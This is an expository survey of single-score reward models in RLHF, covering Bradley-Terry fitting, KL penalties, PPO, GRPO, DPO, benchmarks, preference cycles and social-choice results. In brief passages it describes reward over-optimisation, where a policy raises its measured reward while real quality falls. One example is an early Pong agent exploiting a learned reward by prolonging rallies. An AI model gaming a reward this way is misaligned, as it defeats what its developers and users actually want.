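# Single-score reward models and other ways of modelling human preferences in RLHF

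## Preference models in RLHF: the basic set-up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good. A training run produces far more answers than anyone could read, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, called the preference model, to predict them. The preference model then replaces the human judges for the rest of the training.

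A preference model usually takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would like better. Researchers call this a single-score or scalar reward model. They call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

### The pipeline

The method became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the researchers sampled several answers from their models to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. The researchers used these rankings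 to train a reward model to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. Third, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This third step used no new human labels. Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

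The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These preferences come from about 40 people and reflect the instructions OpenAI gave them. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have aligned the models to a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

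### From comparisons to scores

A contractor who prefers answer A to answer B has not given either one a number. To train a scoring model on such choices, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It holds that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

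Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 69 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where a difference of 0.8 corresponds to about 139 Elo points.

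Training runs the formula backwards. The developers have the choices and look for scores that make those choices probable. For each comparison they compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the model's parameters to reduce its average over the data. If the contractor in the example chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the contractor chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the adjustment pushes the two scores towards each other. A confident mistake costs much more: had the model put A ahead by 8 points and the contractor chosen B, the loss would be about 8.

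Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction. If we add 10, A scores 11.2 and B scores 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and the probability still 0.69. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Doubling the scores does change the prediction, since a difference of 1.6 gives a probability of 0.83. The data therefore determine the differences between scores but not the zero point, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

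A reward model is an ordinary language model with a small change to its architecture. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with a single linear output, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the answer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives this as the default design and shows the loss as one line of code. Because the reward model starts from a trained language model, it already handles language well and has to learn only the preferences.

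Scoring each answer separately also saves computation. Nine answers to a prompt make 36 pairs, but the reward model processes only nine texts. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to reduce computation and partly because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

### Training the policy against the score

A reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, mostly ones that the starting model produced. If the policy moves far from that range, it may find answers that score highly and that people would dislike. Over-optimisation is the name for this: the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In place of the bare score, the policy receives

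r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, π₀(y | x) the probability under the starting model, and β a constant that the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Take an answer that scores 1.2 and has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23, and the policy receives 0.97. An answer has to earn its extra probability by scoring well enough to pay for it.

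Two algorithms turn these rewards into changes in the policy.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO compares the reward with a forecast from another learned network, the value function. It makes an answer's tokens more likely where the reward was higher than the forecast and less likely where it was lower. To limit the size of each step, it removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value before the update.

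DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the value function and samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely.

GRPO uses considerably less memory than PPO because it drops the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy. PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

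GRPO subtracts the mean score of a group of answers from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, for example, have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.59, so they become roughly 1.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Adding 10 to every score, or multiplying every score by 10, would give the same results. This suits a reward model that has learned only from comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* points out. But when the scores in a group are nearly equal, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the differences between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook to which Lambert's chapter belongs, notes this for questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong, and reports a proposal to drop the division. With a learned reward model, the magnified differences may be mostly noise.

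### Measuring a preference model

The simplest test of a preference model is its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out contractors 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were used in training.

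Those figures are close to the rate at which the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another, which was 72.6%. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for such disagreement. If people split 69 to 31 over a pair of answers, even a perfect model will be wrong about 31 people in every 100.

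Accuracies from different datasets are hard to compare, so researchers also use shared benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instruction following ("Answer without the letter u"), focus (whether an answer keeps to the question) and ties. In the first five, each prompt comes with four answers, one of them right, and a model earns the point by ranking it first. Random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the right answers' scores are closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The best model in the paper, a reward model with 8 billion parameters,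 scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instruction following.

RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a model can recognise correct answers rather than predict people's choices. Two language models had to agree on an answer's factual accuracy, programs checked whether it followed instructions, and the researchers verified the mathematics by hand. They used these checks instead of a vote because they regarded preferences as too subjective a target. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics*, a study of judges that work from written criteria, tested on it but left out the ties because they did not fit the task of picking one best answer from four.

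Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness in best-of-N sampling and in PPO. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates several answers and the reward model selects one to keep. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was much weaker for PPO, which trains a policy against the reward model. The researchers trained policies against 17 reward models, and scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. A new kind of preference model that scores highest on a benchmark therefore still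 needs to be tested in training.

### Where the set-up came from

Psychologists were turning comparisons into scales long before computers could learn from them. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a law for judgements of physical quantities and of quality or opinion, such as the excellence of school work. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) restated it as a relation between the psychological distance separating two things and the probability that an observer tells them apart correctly. Ideally, the law applied to one observer who judged each pair several hundred times. RLHF instead pools a few judgements from each of many people, over answers that mostly appear once. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the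 1920s.

Early work on teaching computer agents instead took numbers directly from people. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the TAMER framework, in which a person watches an agent act and rewards or punishes it. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) calls this feedback "simple scalar reinforcement". The agent learns to predict the person's signal and can then choose the action with the highest prediction.

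*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) joined the two traditions. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person could prefer one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The researchers fitted the network to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted rewards.

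The method needed little human effort. With 700 comparisons, agents performed almost as well on the robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 900, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had written a reward. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. This was an early case of a policy exploiting gaps in a learned reward.

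Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from, using perfect artificial feedback instead of people. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

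### Three places for a number

These systems differ in where they use numbers. The person's answer, the preference model's output, and the signal that the training algorithm receives can each be a number. TAMER used numbers for all three. Christiano and colleagues stopped asking the person for a number but kept the other two, and InstructGPT did the same.

People's judgments often contain more information than the training uses. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, lists ratings from 1 to 5, a thumb up or down, written criticism, and the eight-point scale on which people compared answers for early versions of Anthropic's Claude. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer and stores the ratings separately. A contractor may record that answer A is far better than answer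 B, but the reward model learns only that A was preferred.

PPO and GRPO as described above need a number for every answer. If a preference model returns something else, such as a written verdict, its output has to be converted into a number before either algorithm can use it. The main exception is the Nash objective, which is defined by comparing policies with each other. Under this objective, training aims for a policy whose answers lose to any other policy's answers no more than half the time. Even then, an algorithm may use the probability of winning as its reward.

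The table compares the main alternatives with the standard form. "Same" means that the entry is unchanged from the first row.

| Form | Person's answer | Preference model's output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | A choice between two answers | One score per answer | That score |
| Ratings | A number for each answer | Same | Same |
| Rankings | An order of three or more answers | Same | Same |
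| Pairwise preference model | Same | The probability that one answer beats another | A win rate, or a Nash objective |
| Multi-score model | Often a rating for each quality | A score for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety | Usually one weighted total |
| Distributional reward model | Same, or ratings | A range of possible scores | Usually one value taken from the range |
| Generative reward model | Same | A written assessment, then a score or verdict | A number taken from the verdict |
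| Rubric | Often a list of criteria | A check of the answer against each criterion | Usually a total over the criteria |

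## What a single score can represent, and why training uses one

Most alternatives to the single-score reward model change how people give feedback or what the preference model returns, but still give the training algorithm a number. This is partly because numbers are easy to produce and combine. Using a single score also means assuming that people's preferences fit on one scale, which holds only under exact mathematical conditions.

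### Why training uses a number

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They estimate how the policy's average reward would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. In its simplest form the estimate is

gradient of the average reward = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where the average runs over sampled answers and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. An answer with a reward of 2 pulls twice as hard as an answer with a reward of 1, and a negative reward pushes the other way. The algorithm multiplies by the reward and takes an average, which is why it needs a number for every answer.

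Scoring also takes little compute. A reward model scores N answers in N passes, while a model that compares two answers at a time needs N(N − 1)/2 passes to cover every pair. That is 64 passes against 2,016 for a GRPO group of 64 answers, and 500 against 124,750 for picking the best of 500. The pairwise counts double if the comparing model's output depends on which answer comes first. Comparing every answer with one fixed reference takes only about N passes, and a knockout tournament finds a winner in N − 1. The outcome may then depend on the choice of reference or on the draw, whereas an answer's score is the same whatever else is in the group.

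Ouyang and colleagues found a related advantage when training the reward model. Each of nine answers to a prompt appears in eight comparisons, and when they shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Putting all 36 comparisons from a prompt into one batch solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that averaging the loss over the batch also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating training, since they yield far more comparisons.

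A numerical score can also be combined with other terms, such as the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that favours policies giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered the model's results on some standard language tests. A developer could likewise subtract a penalty for length or add a point when code passes its tests. Each term needs a weight relative to the score, and the Bradley-Terry model at least gives the score a unit, since one more point multiplies the predicted odds of winning a comparison by e, about 2.7.

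### The score inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the usual RLHF objective and shows that the policy still implicitly defines a score for each answer.

For a given prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The solution is

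π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π = π\*.

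Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. But the formula also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. This leaves β log(π / π₀) as the score of an answer. DPO puts this score into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until the scores fit people's choices.

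Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and β is 0.4. If training raises A's probability to 0.88 and lowers B's to 0.12, A's implicit score is 0.4 × log(0.88 / 0.5), or about 0.23, and B's is 0.4 × log(0.12 / 0.5), or about −0.57. The difference is 0.8, so the policy implicitly predicts that people choose A 69% of the time. A separate reward model with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would predict the same.

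Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in the form β log(π / π₀) by shifting all the scores for a given prompt by the same amount. This shift changes neither the best policy nor the predicted choices. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) distinguishes two approximations in standard RLHF. The first is to replace comparisons between answers with a separate score for each answer, and the second is to rely on the reward model for answers unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second because it has no reward model, but it keeps the first, so any limit on what Bradley-Terry scores can represent also applies to DPO.

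### When scores can reproduce people's choices

Scores that only need to rank a finite set of answers in a person's order of preference exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two answers, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the person finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. When both conditions hold, each answer's score can be the number of answers in the set that it is at least as good as.

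The Bradley-Terry model has to match percentages as well as the order. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and under Bradley-Terry the log-odds that people prefer A to B equal r(A) − r(B). Going round a loop of three answers, the differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that this condition is also sufficient. If the comparisons link all the answers together, Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

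Preferences can follow a consistent order and still fail this test. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. These preferences fit the order A, B, C. But 70% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.85, and Bradley-Terry adds the log-odds for A over B and B over C, so it requires log-odds of 1.69 for A over C, which is 84%. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts about 64% for A over B and for B over C, and about 76% for A over C.

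A preference cycle is inconsistent with a single ordering too. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, again 70% of the time each. The log-odds now sum to 2.54. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. At equal scores, A beats B 20 percentage points more often than predicted, which pushes A's score up, and beats C 20 points less often than predicted, which pushes it down by the same amount. The same is true of B and C, so no score changes. Because the loss is a convex function of the scores, no better solution exists.

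This fit has an average loss of 0.693 and a held-out accuracy of 50%. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a loss of 0.611 and an accuracy of 70%. More comparisons of the same kind would not change these figures. Models that take two answers together can represent the cycle, but *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, points out that such methods in effect abandon reward modelling.

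Ordinary preference data would rarely reveal a cycle like this one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that an answer typically appears in only one comparison. Two answers to a prompt can't form a cycle, so some pair of scores always fits them. A contractor who ranks nine answers can't express a cycle either, because a ranking puts them in a single order. A poor fit would show up only indirectly, when the reward model has to use the same parameters for many similar prompts.

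### What training recovers when no score fits

Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the conditions hold. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in either case, training returns the scores whose predicted percentages are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, the weights make no difference if true Bradley-Terry scores exist and the comparisons cover the relevant pairs, but they affect the result if no true scores exist.

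In the 70% cycle, the ranking depends on which pair the developers leave out. If they never compare C with A, the scores fit the remaining data perfectly, with A scoring 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 84% of the time, when 70% would choose C. If the developers left out the comparison of A with B instead, B would score highest.

Xing gives a case in which the fit gets the order wrong even though the majorities contain no cycle. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. A wins both its comparisons, so it should rank first. But if each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts B about 0.12 above A, because B's one-sided win over C raises its score more than two narrow wins raise A's. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), a statistics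 paper, warns that fitting scores to cyclic data causes the most severe distortion when the data record only wins and losses, as most RLHF data do.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a kind of data that Bradley-Terry scores fit, in which the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among the chosen answers divided by its frequency among the rejected ones, so a score of 1.2 means it is about 3.3 times as common among the chosen. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar result without assuming Bradley-Terry, finding that DPO shifts probability towards answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. The answers are far from independent when someone produces the chosen one by editing the rejected one. Such pairs suggest that scores may not fit,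 but they don't prove it, because scores can sometimes reproduce the preferences in dependent data.

To check the theory, Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial preferences that no set of scores could match and trained a small network on them. With 131,072 comparisons, the network's predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for similar preferences that did follow Bradley-Terry.

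They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on data from one of the four, UltraFeedback. For each dataset they measured the margin, which is the typical gap between the learned scores, and the connectivity, which is roughly how well the training comparisons determine score differences in the test data.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
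|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. However, four datasets are too few to establish much, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. The test labels also came from another reward model, so a single score was certain to fit them.

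Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. After a correction for noise, the best single-score fit lost about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas the 70% cycle would lose 0.12 bits. The cycles are probably real, but single scores describe these votes very well. Because the votes pool many prompts and many people, and pooling people can create cycles by itself, the study can't show how often one person has cyclic preferences among answers to one prompt.

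DPO can also misfit because its scores have to come from the policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers whose true scores are A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore favour A only by making B less likely. If most of the data compare A with C, DPO raises θ, because A usually wins. B, the best answer, becomes less likely, and the average true score falls below its starting value, even though the choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A separate reward model could have learned all three scores from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then have lowered θ.

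Real language models have billions of parameters instead of one, but the number of possible answers is vastly larger, so the same mechanism can operate. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to DPO's loss to absorb part of the misfit, and their version consistently predicted unseen preferences better than standard DPO.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model is meant to pick out good answers, not to match percentages. For that it needs only what they call order consistency, which means ranking any two answers in the same order as their true scores. The scale can be stretched or squeezed as long as the order stays the same. On this view, Bradley-Terry is sufficient for learning the order, but other methods may work as well.

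Their alternative drops the comparison from the loss. It labels each chosen answer "good" and each rejected answer "bad", then trains an ordinary classifier on single answers. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score, so the result is still a single-score reward model.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models labelled the training data in place of human judges, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model scored that answer. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

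The error rate in human data probably falls in the range that favoured the classifiers. If every disagreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were a mistake, and all the contractors made mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%. Some disagreements are surely differences of taste, so the comparison is rough.

These experiments can't show what happens when no true score exists, because the artificial judges had one. They also tested only selection from a batch, where only the order of the scores matters. Policy-gradient training averages the scores, and an average depends on their sizes. Suppose three answers score 3, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time averages 1.5, which beats a policy that always gives the middle answer. If the middle score were 2 instead of 1, the order would be the same but the second policy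 would win. In principle, a policy could avoid this problem by always giving the best answer, but the KL penalty and the limits of the model prevent that. In the DPO derivation, the best policy's probabilities also depend on the differences between scores. Order consistency is therefore a good argument for using simpler reward models in best-of-N sampling, but a weaker one for using them in PPO or GRPO.

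### Equal, incomparable or hard to judge

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean that people choose each answer half the time. Equal scores can have different causes. The answers may be equally good, or they may be part of a cycle like the one above. People may also see no basis for comparing them, or miss a difference that matters.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) focus on the lack of a basis for comparison. They argue that two options are sometimes good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal. Their example is choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedom.

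Philosophers' standard test for telling this from equality is to improve one option slightly. Suppose moving now comes with a small sum of money. Someone who regarded the options as exactly equal would now choose to move, so someone who still can't choose did not regard them as equal. No scores can represent this person's preferences. If staying and moving have the same score, and moving with the money scores higher than moving without it, then moving with the money must also score higher than staying, which implies a preference the person doesn't have.

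In RLHF, the information is often lost when the data is collected. If a contractor has to choose between two answers they can't compare, the dataset records an ordinary preference. Christiano and colleagues left out of training any pair of clips that people declined to compare, but the reward model still gave both clips a score and so ranked them. A model that compares answers in pairs doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a probability of 50% is as ambiguous as equal scores.

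*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) draws a strong conclusion from this, that learning from preferences is reliable only if people always have a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and propose training AI systems on standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* answers that these standards can conflict in the same way. A good assistant should be both frank and kind, for example, and someone still has to choose between the two when they conflict.

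Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score is useful because it is compact and extends to answers nobody has judged. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give almost no information about new cases. They suggest that a replacement should stay compact but allow for hard choices, for example by using several scores or a range of values.

Xing models how people choose between answers when they can miss differences in quality. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format, plus the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention a person gives it. A near-even split may mean that the answers are close, or that one contains a serious flaw few people notice. The number of judgements needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires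 about a hundred times as many judgements. Choices alone can't separate quality from attention and defaults, however many are collected. The model is theoretical, and Xing says that the Chatbot Arena results are consistent with it but don't show that inattention caused the cycles.

### The axioms behind a single reward

Reinforcement learning has its own general claim about numbers, the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it is true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over outcomes, which for a language model means preferences between policies, and list five axioms:

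- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is preferable or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: there are no cycles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then mixing both with the same share of a third option C leaves the order unchanged.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the event.

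The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They hold exactly when each outcome can be given a number so that ranking options by their average number reproduces the preferences. The fifth is new, and is needed to split that number into rewards for separate steps, each depending only on the latest event. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already shown that the classic axioms don't guarantee rewards that simply add up over time. In InstructGPT, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the reward model scores the full text of both together, so the first four axioms are enough. The fifth matters for long tasks with a reward at each step.

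The papers by Bowling and colleagues and by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree on more than their titles suggest. Bowling and colleagues' *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* itself distinguishes being indifferent from having no preference, and says that completeness rules out the latter. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, who co-wrote that paper, joins Ho and Harutyunyan in warning that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five axioms and should ask whether they suit the goal.

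The two sides differ over how much human inconsistency matters. Bowling and colleagues respond to the psychological evidence of irrational choices by arguing that a person may choose inconsistently and still have a goal that satisfies the axioms. This is a fair defence for developers who state their own goal and are willing to settle every trade-off, but it helps less in RLHF, where the goal has to be learned from people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

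Independence can also fail for a sensible goal. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose answers are harmful no more than 5% of the time. Policy A has a helpfulness of 6 and a harm rate of 4%, and policy B has a helpfulness of 8 and a harm rate of 8%. The developer prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with a policy that refuses everything and so has zero helpfulness and zero harm. The mixture with A has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm rate of 2%, and the mixture with B has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm rate of 4%. Both are within the limit, so the developer now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with hard limits can violate independence.

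Even where all the axioms hold, the scores in RLHF may not measure how much better one answer is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers measure this for outcomes because they are based on choices between gambles, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are based on how often people choose one answer over another. Suppose 95 people in 100 prefer an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, while only 60 in 100 notice a dangerous dose in some medical advice and reject it. The typing error then lowers the score by 2.9 points and the dangerous dose by 0.4, so a policy trained to raise its average score has about seven times as much to gain from fixing the typing error.

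These problems arise in getting the right score from people's choices. Using a single score as the training signal is much less restrictive. By the formula behind DPO, any policy that gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce is the best policy for some reward, β log(π / π₀). That includes the policy with the 5% limit on harm. A developer could train this policy by subtracting a penalty for harm from the score and raising the penalty until the harm rate fell to 5%. The size of the penalty would depend on the prompts and the starting model, so the developer would have to find it during training and could not work it out from people's comparisons.

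## Mathematical results on combining many people's preferences

Developers train a reward model on many people's judgements, usually without including who made each one. When those people want different things, giving each answer a single score means combining their preferences by some rule. Developers rarely choose this rule, because it follows from their method of fitting the scores. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to identify the rule and compare it with others.

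### Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each percentage below is the share of raters who prefer the answer on the left to the one at the top.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

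Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single-score reward model always ranks answers by their average win rates if it has unlimited data, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. Voting theorists call this ordering the Borda count.

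Ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by average win rate because of how the scores are fitted. Raising an answer's score slightly reduces the loss if the answer wins more often in the data than the scores predict, and increases it if the answer wins less often. At the best fit, no small change to a score reduces the loss, so each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. For example, B's predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%, as in the table. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted average win rate, and therefore a higher real one.

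Removing C reverses the result. A then scores 0.41 higher than B, because the only comparison left is between those two and 60% of raters choose A. C changes the winner even though every rater ranks it below B, because B's score gains more from comparisons with C than A's does. How often C appears also matters, as it can whenever no set of scores fits the preference data exactly. If A and B are equally common in the data, B scores highest when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A scores highest when C makes up less.

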